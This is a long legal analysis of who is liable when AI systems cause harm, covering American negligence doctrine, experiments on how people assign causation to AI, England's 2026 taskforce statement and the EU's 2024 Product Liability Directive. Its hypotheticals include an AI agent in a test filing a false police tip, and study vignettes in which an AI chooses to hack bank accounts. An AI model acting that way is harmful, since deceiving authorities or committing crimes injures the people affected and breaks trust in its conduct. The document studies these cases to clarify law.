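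Foreseeability can defeat a negligence claim at three points in American law. A judge may consider it in deciding whether the defendant owed a duty of care, and a jury may consider it in deciding breach and proximate cause. Abungu's main concern is duty, because a judge can end the case on that question before a jury hears it. States differ widely on how foreseeability affects duty. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed it from the question, and Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty unless there are strong policy reasons against one. New York looks closely at the facts of each case.

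Abungu proposes that courts keep the existing rules wherever they already favour plaintiffs. Where judges now decide duty by examining the particular facts, they should instead treat personal injury from an autonomous agent's misuse, misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) or malfunction as a foreseeable category of harm. Juries should still decide breach and proximate cause on the facts, so that a careful developer can still win. In states that allow policy exceptions, Abungu would limit them to extraordinary situations, such as a threat to national security.

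In one of Abungu's examples, an agent that schedules hospital operations wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. Under the most demanding approach to duty, the developer could argue that nobody could have foreseen this interaction between its planning software and the hospital's data. The judge would, under the proposal, ask only whether a malfunctioning agent had injured someone, and the case would move on to the question of breach.

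The proposal might not help the man in Philadelphia, because it covers only claims against developers for injuries to life, body or mental well-being. Two days in a cell would probably not qualify unless they had also made him ill. The duty stage would still matter to him, because in *Althaus v. Cohen* (2000) Pennsylvania's Supreme Court made the foreseeability of the harm one of five factors in deciding whether a duty exists.

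The best argument against Abungu is that developers of agents like Haiku can choose only between building an unpredictable agent and building none. The more transparent alternatives that Abungu lists include decision trees, rule-based systems and shallow neural networks, none of which could read an arbitrary web page, think of a task and carry it out. Building the agent is still a choice, but a plaintiff could use it to prove negligence only by persuading a jury that it is careless to build language models at all.

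The argument is much stronger when it is about how a company uses its model. Anthropic chose to pick the pages at random, to use live sites and to leave forms open. It could have made each choice differently without giving up the model, and it has since turned off live internet access for these tests. The man does not need a theory about neural networks to argue from these facts, but he would need other evidence that these precautions were practical in July, since later improvements generally cannot be used to prove negligence.

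A second difficulty is that a developer can choose to make a system unpredictable without foreseeing the harm it does. The law already holds people strictly liable for harm done by dangerous things that they keep and cannot fully control. The owner of a tiger pays for the harm it does, however careful the owner was. If unpredictability is the reason for making developers pay, it seems more honest to argue for strict liability than to call every harm foreseeable.

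Critics of broad descriptions worry that negligence would turn into strict liability without anyone deciding that it should. The worry is partly justified, but even if every injury by an agent counts as foreseeable, the plaintiff still has to prove a breach. Suppose that Anthropic had run the test on copies of websites, behind software that blocked all outgoing messages, and that a fault nobody could have detected had let the tip through. The detained man would suffer the same harm. He would win under strict liability but lose in negligence because Anthropic had taken proper care, just as a court would not blame a parent who had supervised a child properly.

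The distinction disappears if jurors infer the breach from the harm, reasoning that a careful company's model would not have lied to the police. Foreseeability gives a judge one way to stop that reasoning, but a very broad description makes this harder. Abungu would apply the broad category only to duty, but admits that the argument about developers' choices also affects how far their responsibility extends. A plaintiff's lawyer would make that argument to the jury.

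Abungu discusses a related objection from Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating to taking foreseeability out of duty. They argue that if nobody could have foreseen a harm, making the defendant pay for it will not lead to better precautions. Abungu replies that foreseeability would still matter at the later stages, and that easier access to compensation is worth having for its own sake. The first reply is convincing, but the second is a reason to compensate victims whether or not anyone was careless, so it supports strict liability better than it supports a wider test of negligence.

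Abungu is content to leave breach and proximate cause to juries, arguing that they treat both sides fairly. The evidence for this is mostly the legal rules that juries are supposed to apply. Psychologists have begun to study the separate question of how ordinary people actually assign causation to an AI system.

### How people assign causation to an AI

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five online studies with nearly 700 people from Britain and the United States. Participants read a short story in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts and people lose money. They then rated each actor from 0 to 100 on how much it had caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without each actor's contribution, a question close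 to the but-for test.

In the first study, 50 people read about a user who asked an AI system to make money. The system decided by itself to do this by hacking. On average, participants rated the AI 80 for causation and the user 42. They also rated the AI as better able to foresee the loss, at 68 compared with 38 for the user.

The second study varied how much the AI decided. When the user told it to hack the accounts, participants rated the user 82 for causation and the AI 62. When the user only asked for money and the AI chose the method, the user scored 51 and the AI 80. When the AI also chose the goal, deciding to seek money to gain influence, the scores were 48 and 78. Participants' ratings depended on whether the AI had chosen the illegal act, and changed little when it had also chosen the goal. Haiku's case lies somewhere between these stories, because the model chose its own task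 but Anthropic had told it to choose one.

Participants' answers about what would have happened otherwise are more troubling for the law. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants thought the loss depended about equally on the user and the AI, with no significant difference, but they still rated the user 20 points higher as a cause. In the third study, an AI told a person to hack the accounts. The person scored about 83 for causation and the AI about 57, again with no significant difference in how much the loss depended on each. Participants' causation ratings evidently reflected something besides but-for causation. Carro and Lagnado suggest that it was mainly intention and autonomy.

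These results support critics of the phrase "substantial factor", because they suggest that jurors may disregard the but-for question even when their own answer to it is clear.

The fourth study, with 159 people in the final sample, is the closest to a lawsuit because it added the developer. In one version, the developer's tests had shown that the system could attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the developer had not run the tests. Participants held the developer highly responsible in both versions. Where the AI had chosen the hacking itself, they rated the developer about as causal as the AI, although the developer was much further removed from the loss. Adding the developer lowered the user's scores but left the AI's almost unchanged.

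In the hypothetical Philadelphia case, this suggests that Anthropic would gain little from telling a jury that the model acted on its own, because jurors might agree and still regard the company as a cause. It also suggests that a business that deploys someone else's agent has a reason to keep the developer in the case, since the developer's presence may make the business look less responsible.

The two versions of the developer received similar scores for causation and blame. This is surprising because the law usually treats a company that ignores a known danger as worse than one that failed to look for it, and the difference can decide whether a jury may award punitive damages. The two versions also differed in what the user had asked for, which confounds the comparison. Still, a judge should probably not assume that jurors will notice the legal distinction without help.

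The last study divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen to hack, the tool scored 78 for causation and the language model 69. The user scored 25, compared with 51 when a similar group read about a single AI system, although the user had done the same thing in both stories. Lawyers for a deployer could therefore help their client by describing the system as several components. If two separately built agents had been involved, a court would need a more exact definition of a cause.

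These studies are better evidence of the intuitions jurors bring to court than of the verdicts they would reach. The participants worked alone and read a few paragraphs in which the facts were undisputed, whereas jurors hear weeks of evidence, receive instructions from a judge and have to persuade each other. Rating someone 60 out of 100 as a cause is also different from deciding that they more likely than not caused a harm. And everyone recognises bank hacking as a crime, whereas a model filling in the wrong form looks more like a mistake.

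Judges can address those intuitions by asking jurors whether the harm would have happened anyway, as a separate question, before asking whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor. The participants answered the first question sensibly but did not rely on it when they rated the causes.

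## England's 2026 legal statement on liability for AI harms

Judges rather than juries decide almost all negligence claims in England, and few cases about AI have reached them. On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a 130-page statement on how existing law would apply when an AI system does harm that nobody intended. The taskforce is a group of judges, lawyers and academics, supported by the Ministry of Justice, that promotes the use of English law for new technology. Sir Geoffrey Vos, then the head of civil justice in England and Wales, chaired the taskforce, and six barristers drafted the statement.

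The statement does not bind courts. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) quotes its warning that "nothing in it should be relied upon as being relevant to any particular circumstances." Judges may well follow it anyway. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* reports that courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

The taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous", meaning that the link between input and output is unpredictable, the reasoning is opaque and the user has limited control over the result. Bristows' *Can AI be sued?*, an account of the earlier draft, says the taskforce considered focusing on adaptability instead, but decided that any legal problem this raised would already arise from autonomy. That seems wrong for causation, because an expert can rerun an opaque system that never changes, but can rerun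 one that has since learned from its users only if someone saved the old version.

### The but-for test and missing evidence

The taskforce sees no general difficulty in applying the but-for test, because in many cases the system's autonomy has no bearing on what caused the loss. One of its examples of negligence is a radiologist who fails to use an AI tool that is very good at finding tumours. A court would ask whether the tool would have found the patient's tumour in time to help, and could answer without knowing how the tool recognises tumours. According to the Law Gazette, Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, said at the launch that in most real examples the cause of harm is someone's use of AI or decision not to use it.

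The draft also discussed a fridge that catches fire and burns down a house. The manufacturer is liable for the defective fridge whether the fault lay in its AI system or in a capacitor. Claimants' lawyers objected in the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers' response to the draft, *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), that the victim would have the fridge but probably not the software, which an update might have changed just before the fire.

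The but-for test is harder to apply when a court cannot work out what would have happened with proper care. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) gives two possible reasons: the evidence may be missing, or the answer may be conceptually impossible to determine. Even in the second case, a court that asks only what is more likely than not may be able to decide. Suppose a properly designed chatbot would have given the same dangerous answer in 30% of runs. There may be no further fact about what it would have said on the night in question, but the court can use the 30% figure. The test is harder to apply if nobody can measure that percentage.

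If evidence is missing because of the defendant's breach, judges can view the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically. The authority is *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), in which an employer had failed to measure the noise that a worker blamed for his deafness. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, reports that the taskforce would extend this approach to a developer that failed to make its application record certain inputs when it should have.

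A claimant can rely on *Keefe* only if the defendant had a duty to keep the record. A court might decide that a reasonable developer need not save a daily copy of a recommendation system that learns from clicks. Someone harmed by a version that no longer exists would then be unable to rely on *Keefe*, whereas the EU's new product liability rules let a court presume causation in some such cases.

Experts can fill some gaps with experiments. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* mentions simulations that compare different inputs or guardrails, much like the test runs in the Philadelphia example.

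### Fairchild and the limits of science

The taskforce points to *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002) for cases where a gap in scientific knowledge prevents proof of causation. Several employers had carelessly exposed the same workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer. Nobody could tell whose asbestos had caused the cancer, so the but-for test could not be met against any employer. The House of Lords held that it was enough for each employer to have materially increased the risk.

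Judges allow this exception only if the claimant shows that current science makes it inherently impossible to prove causation on the balance of probabilities, and that the defendant's breach increased the risk of the harm that occurred. The competing causes must also work in much the same way. In *Wilsher v Essex* (1988), too much oxygen was one of several quite different possible causes of a premature baby's blindness, and the House of Lords would not let the claimant succeed just by showing an increased risk.

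The taskforce suggests that "the scientific impossibility of showing the correct counterfactual" might lead a court to treat opaque AI systems in a similar way. A&O Shearman notes that courts have not applied *Fairchild* outside personal injury, though some lawyers argue that they could. Unless they do, the exception won't help people who lose money because of an AI system.

AI also fits the first condition less well than it seems to. The asbestos employers could not have kept any record that would have identified the fibre that caused the disease. With an AI system, a log and a saved copy would often be enough to identify the cause, and science does not prevent anyone from keeping them. A model that nobody has trained fits the condition better, but someone with enough money could train it, and a judge may be unwilling to call an experiment impossible because it is expensive.

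A generous reading would change the law a great deal. In the earlier example, careless training raised an agent's rate of dangerous errors by half, and every victim lost. Under *Fairchild*, they could all win, since a rise of that size is a material increase in risk. An 18% increase was enough in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), a mesothelioma case with a single careless employer. The damages might be smaller, because *Barker v Corus* (2006) made each defendant liable only in proportion to the risk it had created, and Parliament reversed that rule only for mesothelioma.

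### Material contribution to damage

After the consultation, the taskforce added a discussion of material contribution to damage, the principle behind *Bonnington Castings*. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the principle requires that several parties each contributed to a single harm in breach of a duty, and that no contribution was necessary or sufficient on its own. Mandagere adds that the harm must be one that would not have happened without the wrongdoers' combined acts. This test is narrower than the one in *Bonnington*, where some of the dust the claimant inhaled was nobody's fault.

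The taskforce sees "no reason in principle" why courts could not apply this to AI, and it relies on the Supreme Court's recent general endorsement of the principle. The court had already reasoned similarly in *FCA v Arch* (2021), a case about insurance for losses from Covid-19. It imagined 20 people pushing a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. No one person's push was necessary or sufficient, yet it seems right to call each a cause. Each also counts as a cause under the NESS test, because each person is a necessary member of some group just large enough to move the bus.

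The statement's own example is less successful. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes it as two waste plants, one run by an AI system, that carelessly discharge equal amounts into a river and together push the pollution above a threshold. If neither discharge would have crossed the threshold alone, each is an ordinary but-for cause and the claimant needs no exception. If either would have crossed it alone, each was sufficient. A contribution that is neither necessary nor sufficient requires at least three equal polluters.

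English courts are limiting the use of material contribution. LexisNexis' *Zgonec-Rozej v Pereira* (2025) reports that the Court of Appeal reaffirmed but-for as the primary test and warned against substituting material contribution for it. CMS's *Rehman & Others v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* describes a case about Covid-19 in care homes, in which the claimants tried to present an increased risk of infection as a contribution to the infection itself. The judge rejected this because it would apply *Fairchild* to ordinary disease claims without its controls.

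### A child and a knife

A claimant who proves factual cause may still face the argument that the AI system's own decision broke the chain of causation, as a superseding cause does in American law. The taskforce answers by comparing an autonomous system to a child, whose acts usually do not break the chain even if they are deliberate. In *Carmarthenshire County Council v Lewis* (1955), a small boy wandered out of a nursery school onto a road, and a lorry driver died swerving to avoid him. The House of Lords held the council liable even though the boy had chosen to walk out, because the school was supposed to prevent that.

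The taskforce therefore thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from a system's autonomous acts, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable" (quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*). Much would depend on what the system can do and how closely someone supervised it or should have. The phrase "of the kind" leaves open how broadly to describe the act, the same problem that arose with the false police tip.

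The comparison with a parent suits deployers better than developers. A parent watches one child and learns its habits, and a business that runs one agent can do something similar. A developer whose system talks to millions of people cannot supervise each conversation. But unlike a parent, it can test the system before release and correct every copy at once.

Scale also makes rare behaviour easier to foresee. Suppose a system does something dangerous once in every million conversations. A business that handles 1,000 conversations a day would expect to wait almost three years to see it. A developer that handles 10 million a day should expect ten cases daily, so it could not honestly call the act unforeseeable, though the business could.

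The comparison with parents fails as the system becomes more capable. Parents become less responsible as a child grows up, because the child can increasingly answer for its own decisions. The taskforce reaches the opposite result for AI, where greater autonomy makes the developer's liability more likely. This is probably the right result, but the comparison does little to support it. An AI system, unlike a grown-up child, cannot be a defendant. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) mentions a plainer policy reason, which is that there might be nobody left to hold responsible if the system's decision broke the chain of causation.

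The hardest cases involve systems that keep learning after release. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers feared that a court might treat new behaviour learned by a system as an intervening act, which would leave injured people with nobody to sue. A court should hesitate to do so where the developer chose to let the system learn from strangers, since learning harmful behaviour is an obvious risk of that choice. But if a deployer taught the system something dangerous that the developer had no reason to expect, the developer has a fair argument that responsibility has passed to the deployer.

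The taskforce treats deliberate misuse differently. A knife maker knows that some people will use knives to commit crimes, but the criminal's independent decision usually breaks the chain of causation. A developer is likewise unlikely to be liable for deliberate misuse unless the system was obviously dangerous, or the developer could and should have prevented it. The more general the system's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for the developer to be liable.

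A&O Shearman doubts the analogy because misuse of an AI model can do far more widespread damage than misuse of a knife. Another difference is that a knife maker has no control over a knife after selling it, whereas a company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can close an account or refuse a request. The exception for a developer with the power to prevent misuse could therefore cover most commercial chatbots, including those in the pending American lawsuits over shootings. It would rarely cover a model whose weights anyone can download.

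### How large is the gap?

The Law Commission, the public body that reviews English law and recommends reforms, had been more worried. In a 2025 discussion paper, it warned that the autonomy and adaptiveness of AI systems could lead to "liability gaps", in which no person is liable for harm. It also raised the radical option of giving some AI systems legal personality, but did not recommend it.

Lavy acknowledged two possible gaps at the launch. One is harm from a system that someone deployed with reasonable care. Strict product liability would not help the victim, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not cover pure software, although the Law Commission is reviewing that. The other is proof of causation, where Lavy said the law might remain uncertain until courts decide cases. He thought this gap more theoretical than real, since courts had found ways to deal with causation in mesothelioma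 cases.

The mesothelioma litigation is less reassuring for the next claimant, because the workers in *Fairchild* lost in the Court of Appeal before they won in the House of Lords, and someone had to pay for both hearings. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers raised this practical problem in its objection to the draft. It said that while the courts' approach is uncertain, any firm that takes such a case runs a very large risk, so injured people will struggle to find a lawyer. Even if a court would eventually close the gap in the law, it still affects people who cannot afford to bring the test case.

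### Three agents and a flood

Suppose three companies each let an AI agent run pumps that drain storm water into the same channel. Each company carelessly left out a software limit that would have limited its agent to releasing 10 units of water. One night a gauge shows 120 units entering the channel, which can carry only 70, and the overflow ruins a baker's shop. No log shows how much each agent released.

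Perhaps each agent released 40 units, for a total of 120. Limiting one agent would have cut the total to 90, and the shop would still have flooded, so no company's breach is a but-for cause. Limiting two would have cut it to 60, which would not have flooded the shop, so no single breach was enough to cause the flood either. With all three limits, the total would have been 30. These facts meet the conditions for material contribution, and the baker could probably recover her whole loss from any of the companies, which could then claim a share from the others. This calculation assumes that the agents ignored one another. If they adjusted to the water level, limiting one might have led the other two to pump more.

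Or perhaps one agent released 100 units and the others 10 each. Then one company caused the flood, and the other two companies' failure to set limits made no difference. The baker has only a one-in-three chance of naming the right company, so she fails the but-for test against all of them. *Fairchild* might make each company liable for having increased the risk, and *Wilsher* is no obstacle because all three risks came from water in the same channel. But a court might not extend *Fairchild* to her, because her loss is damage to property and she can't identify the company because of a missing log rather than the limits of science. Even if it did, *Barker* would probably allow her only a third of her loss from each company, so she would bear the share of any that had gone bankrupt.

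The gauge reads 120 either way, so the baker cannot tell which of these happened. Material contribution requires her to prove that all three companies contributed to the flood, and she cannot. After *Rehman*, a judge is unlikely to accept proof that each contributed to the risk instead.

*Keefe* gives the baker a better chance. If reasonable care required the companies to log their agents' commands, the judge could infer that each company's agent had released enough to matter. A company that had kept its log could show that its agent released only 10 units. If reasonable care did not require logs, the baker would probably lose against all three companies, although at least one of them flooded her shop. Under the American rule for the two careless hunters, each company would have to prove that it was not the cause.

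## The EU Product Liability Directive: presuming defect and causation

The baker would probably lose because nobody had recorded what each company's pumps did. For some injuries, the EU has addressed missing evidence through *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). The directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they took every care. It also lists situations in which a court must presume that a product was defective, that the defect caused the harm, or both.

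Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software is a product. Lawyers disputed whether it was one under the 1985 directive that this one replaces, as Januschewsky notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). The new directive's recitals, which explain the articles but cannot override them, add that software is a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and that the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer.

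The new rules cover products that a company first puts on the EU market, or first puts into service, after 8 December 2026. (A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December.) Older products stay under the 1985 rules. No court has applied the new rules yet.

Suppose that Paul, who lives alone in Germany, buys a household robot in March 2027. It carries laundry and dishes, and the manufacturer can update it over the internet. When new, it slows down at the blind corner outside the bathroom. But Paul spends every evening in his armchair, so the robot never meets anyone at the corner, and it learns to save a few seconds by taking it at full speed. In October a visitor, Ines, steps out of the bathroom. The robot hits her, and she breaks her wrist.

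Under Article 10(1), Ines must prove her injury, a defect in the robot and a causal link between the two. She need not prove that anyone was careless. The directive does not define "causal link", so national courts will probably keep using tests such as the but-for test. As in *Benavides*, they would compare the robot with the same robot without the defect.

### When learned behaviour is a defect

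Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how "any ability to continue to learn" after sale affects the product. According to recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm."

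The manufacturer therefore gains little by arguing that nobody programmed the robot to speed. Ines can argue that people expect a household robot not to run into guests, even in a home that rarely has any. A line in the manual telling owners to keep guests out of the hall would not help the manufacturer either, because under recital 31 a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

Under Article 7, learning is only one of the circumstances a court weighs. The article is therefore narrower than recital 32, which, read alone, would make manufacturers liable for every harmful thing a product learns. If the robot were so light and soft that a collision at full speed hardly ever hurt anyone, a court could find it safe enough despite what it had learned.

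After the accident, the manufacturer might release an update that fixes the robot's speed at corners. Under Article 7(3), a better version does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective. Ines could still use the update as evidence that a safer design was practical.

Accidents involving other people's robots may also help her case. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 case, *Boston Scientific*, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that pacemakers from a group with an unusually high failure rate could count as defective without proof that the particular device was faulty. Recital 30 keeps this idea for products from the same production series. The idea only partly fits learning systems, because every robot of this model leaves the factory with the same way of learning but then learns from a different household. Accidents in other homes are therefore good evidence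 against the learning method, but weak evidence about what Paul's robot had learned.

### Defects that appear after the sale

A manufacturer has a defence under Article 11 if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. Paul's robot, which slowed down properly in March, seems to fit this defence exactly. The same facts would make the injured person's claim difficult in Florida, as explained in the discussion of *Benavides*.

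Article 11(2) removes the defence where the defect is due to software within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it is able to supply updates, even if it never does. Recital 50 expressly includes defects that arise through machine-learning algorithms. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) mentions a reading of the earlier proposal under which a chatbot's unpredictable reasoning would be beyond its manufacturer's control. That reading is hard to defend now, because control depends on being able to change the software, not predict it.

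If the robot could not receive updates, Ines would have to argue that the defect was the learning method, which was there from the start. The manufacturer would be in a stronger position if Paul had installed a "fast mode" written by a hobbyist. Under recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to an add-on merely by leaving it technically possible.

Under the development risk defence, the manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not the company's own knowledge, and recital 52 refers to the whole period of the manufacturer's control. For a connected robot, that period was still running in October, so a paper published in August on robots that stop checking empty rooms could defeat the defence, even though the robot went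 on sale in March. Member states may exclude the defence. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm update, Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering.

Claims normally expire ten years after a product reaches the market, but a "substantial modification" makes it a new product and restarts that period. Under recital 40, an AI system's continuous learning can count as such a modification. Unless product safety rules set a different threshold, the change must affect the hazard and must also alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way not covered by the manufacturer's first risk assessment. On this reading, a system sold in 2025 could come under the new directive because of something it learned in 2028. But if a system changes slightly every day, there is no obvious date on which it became a new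 product.

### Getting the evidence

Ines doesn't know how the robot learns or what it recorded. Article 9 allows her to ask the court to order disclosure once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. A medical report, her own account and Paul's remark that the robot had been getting faster might be enough. She would then ask for the movement log from that evening, a copy of the software with everything it had learned, the pre-release test results, and reports of similar accidents.

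The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. It can order the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form that a non-specialist can understand. Under recital 42, the manufacturer may have to create new documents, but only by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. That probably does not include running new experiments, so Ines could get the robot's saved software but could not make the company train a second robot in a safer way.

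These powers will change existing law more in some countries than in others. According to Reed Smith, Belgium's government accepts that they go beyond the country's current rules on producing documents. In *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD*, the law firm Bird & Bird expects disputes over trade secrets to make cases slower and less certain, and points out that translating technical material for judges is expensive.

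Article 9 requires a defendant to disclose only evidence at its disposal. If the robot overwrites its log every night, the manufacturer has nothing to hand over and has not broken the rule. Ines is better off if a safety law required the robot to keep a log. Recital 46 treats a missing logging function as a breach of that law, and the breach affects what she has to prove.

### What a court must presume

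Under Article 10(2), a court presumes that a product is defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence required by Article 9. If the manufacturer withholds the movement log, Ines no longer has to prove that the robot was defective, but she still has to prove that the defect caused her wrist injury.

The court also presumes a defect if Ines shows that the robot did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the risk of the damage she suffered. A legal speed limit for robots near people would qualify, but a rule about battery fires would not. This resembles the Restatement's risk test for proximate cause.

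The third ground is an "obvious malfunction" during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes. Learned behaviour is hard to classify this way, because the robot did what its training had rewarded and the manufacturer will say that it was working. Ines would also have to prove that the malfunction caused her injury, so this presumption does not help her establish causation.

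Under Article 10(3), the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage if the robot's defectiveness is established and the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect in question." Recital 47 uses a stricter phrase, damage "typically caused by" the defect, which a court is to judge mainly from similar cases.

The difference between the phrases could matter. A broken wrist is consistent with a collision, but most people who break a wrist have fallen over. If everyone agrees that a heavy robot hit Ines at speed, broken bones are typical on either wording. If the manufacturer says that she slipped before the robot reached her, the type of injury is almost no help in deciding whether the robot caused it, and a court that applied the looser wording would presume the fact in dispute. For a new kind of robot, there may also be few similar cases unless the court defines them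 broadly, as collisions with fast-moving machines.

When the presumption does apply, Ines no longer has the difficult task of showing what a better-designed robot would have learned in Paul's flat and whether it would have hit her anyway. The manufacturer has to show this instead, and it has the engineers, the software and the training data.

Article 10(5) lets the manufacturer rebut any of these presumptions. It could rebut the presumption of defect by running the saved software in a copy of the hall and showing that the robot brakes in time whenever a person appears. It could rebut the presumption of causation with footage of Ines slipping first, or with tests showing that a robot moving at a safe speed would also have knocked her down. An expert's general statement that the robot is safe should not be enough. A company that has not saved the October version will struggle to rebut any presumption,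 which gives manufacturers a reason to keep copies even where no law requires it.

### "Excessive difficulties" and "likely"

Article 10(4) is for claimants who still cannot prove their case after disclosure. The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant faces "excessive difficulties" in proving them, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that they are at least "likely".

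Recital 48 makes the first condition fairly easy to meet in a case about AI. Courts should consider, among other things, whether the product uses complex technology, such as machine learning, and whether the claimant would have to explain an AI system's inner workings to prove the causal link. The claimant has to argue that these difficulties exist but does not have to prove them, and the manufacturer may contest them.

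The example about inner workings is not well chosen, because a claimant may not need to explain them, as with the pharmacy chatbot. Ines's real difficulty is that nobody has built the safer robot. That should count too, and perhaps the cost of building it should as well, because the words "in particular" allow for difficulties other than complexity. English courts, by contrast, reserve their *Fairchild* exception for cases where science makes proof impossible. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", although the directive does not clearly allow this.

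"Likely" is harder to define. Suppose, with invented figures, that Paul's robot would knock over 90 of every 100 people it met at that corner, and a robot with a fixed speed limit would knock over 27 of the same 100. If the limit never causes a fall, the defect accounts for 63 of the 90 falls, or 70%. An Irish court, which asks what is more likely than not, would find causation proved without any presumption. A German judge normally has to be convinced of a fact and might find 70% too low, so the outcome could depend on Article 10(4).

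Now suppose the safer robot would knock over 54 people, so that the defect accounts for 40% of the falls. If "likely" means more likely than not, Ines loses in both countries, and the presumption adds nothing to what Irish claimants already have. If it means a lower probability, courts in both countries would hold the manufacturer liable for an injury that the defect probably did not cause. The first meaning seems better, because Recital 48 presents the presumption as relief from national standards that require "a high degree of probability", as Germany's does and Ireland's does not.

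The manufacturer would also argue that Ines faces no excessive difficulty, because the tests gave her a clear answer, even though it went against her. Courts will have to distinguish claimants who cannot find out what happened from those who know but have a weak case.

### Is this liability for mere involvement?

A manufacturer could object that, if a court may presume both defect and causation, the company pays because its product was nearby when someone got hurt. Bird & Bird makes the milder claim that the rules "effectively shift the burden of proof." *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes such presumptions as part of a move towards stricter liability. In its entry in Germany's Lobbyregister (2026), the industry federation BDI complains that the reform tilts a balanced system against industry and invites abusive lawsuits. It wants courts to read the new provisions narrowly.

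Some arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the robot was defective, and a 60% chance that the defect, if there was one, caused the fall. Each is more likely than not, but the chance that a defect caused the fall is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. A judge who presumed both would make the manufacturer pay for an accident that probably wasn't caused by a defect.

One reply relies on the wording of Article 10(4). A claimant who uses it for causation must show a likely link between the defect and the damage, and there can be no such link without a defect. The judge should therefore take the 36% into account and refuse the presumption. On this reading, Article 10(4) lowers the standard of proof in countries where it is high, but claimants must still produce evidence. Recital 48 states the aim of "avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof". A claimant who can show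 only that the robot was in the hall when she fell has not shown that a defect was likely.

The objection is more convincing when two presumptions combine. If the manufacturer withholds the log, the court presumes a defect. Under Article 10(3), the court then presumes causation if a defect "has been established", but it is unclear whether a presumed defect counts. If it does, Ines could win with a plausible story, a withheld log and an injury typical of the defect. That comes close to liability for involvement, but the company could have avoided it by handing over the log.

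According to Mondaq, the Court of Justice had already let national courts infer both defect and causation in vaccine cases in *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), if the evidence was serious, specific and consistent, even without scientific consensus. Lemaire (2019) notes in *Causal presumptions and defective products in EU Law* that the decision was widely criticised. The directive goes further by requiring courts to draw the inference in certain circumstances.

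### What other people did

The manufacturer might blame Paul, because the robot learned its shortcut from his habits. Under Article 13(1), a third party's act or omission does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if the defect also caused the damage. Ines can recover full compensation from the manufacturer, which may then claim a share from Paul if national law allows it.

In *Benavides*, Tesla owed only its own third of the compensation. Under a rule like Article 13(1), the driver's carelessness would not have reduced what Tesla owed.

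The injured person's own fault, by contrast, can reduce the compensation or rule it out under Article 13(2). Suppose that in August the manufacturer had offered an update to fix the robot's speed at corners, and Paul had ignored it. If the robot had then hit Paul, a court could have reduced his compensation. Ines had no say over the update, so Paul's neglect should not count against her.

Even here, the result may depend on how Ines's lawyers describe the defect. Under recital 51, a manufacturer is not liable for a missing safety update if it supplied the update and the owner failed to install it. The manufacturer can use this defence if Ines complains that Paul's robot lacked the August update. She should instead argue that the robot's learning method was defective when it left the factory.

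### Harms outside the directive

Article 6 covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes damage to the defective product itself, to property used only for work, and to data used even partly for work. Only individuals, not companies, can claim for their losses. Ines can recover her medical costs and lost income, and compensation for pain to the extent that national law provides it.

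Under recital 24, pure financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves lead to liability. These are large gaps for AI agents. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries the agent causes, but not for purely financial losses. The directive would probably not help the man in the hypothetical Philadelphia case, or the baker if she used her shop only for business.

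Recital 13 also excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. A chatbot is software, but its advice closely resembles information, so courts may have to make the same awkward distinction between an app and its expression that Judge Conway made in *Garcia*. People whose losses fall outside the directive can still sue under national law, usually by proving fault.

### National laws

A directive takes effect through national legislation, which all 27 member states must have in force by 9 December 2026. Many will be late. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five, including Spain and Greece, with no known progress. Germany has since finished. Januschewsky reports that its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, and that Austria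 still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland must also implement the directive, although it is outside the EU.

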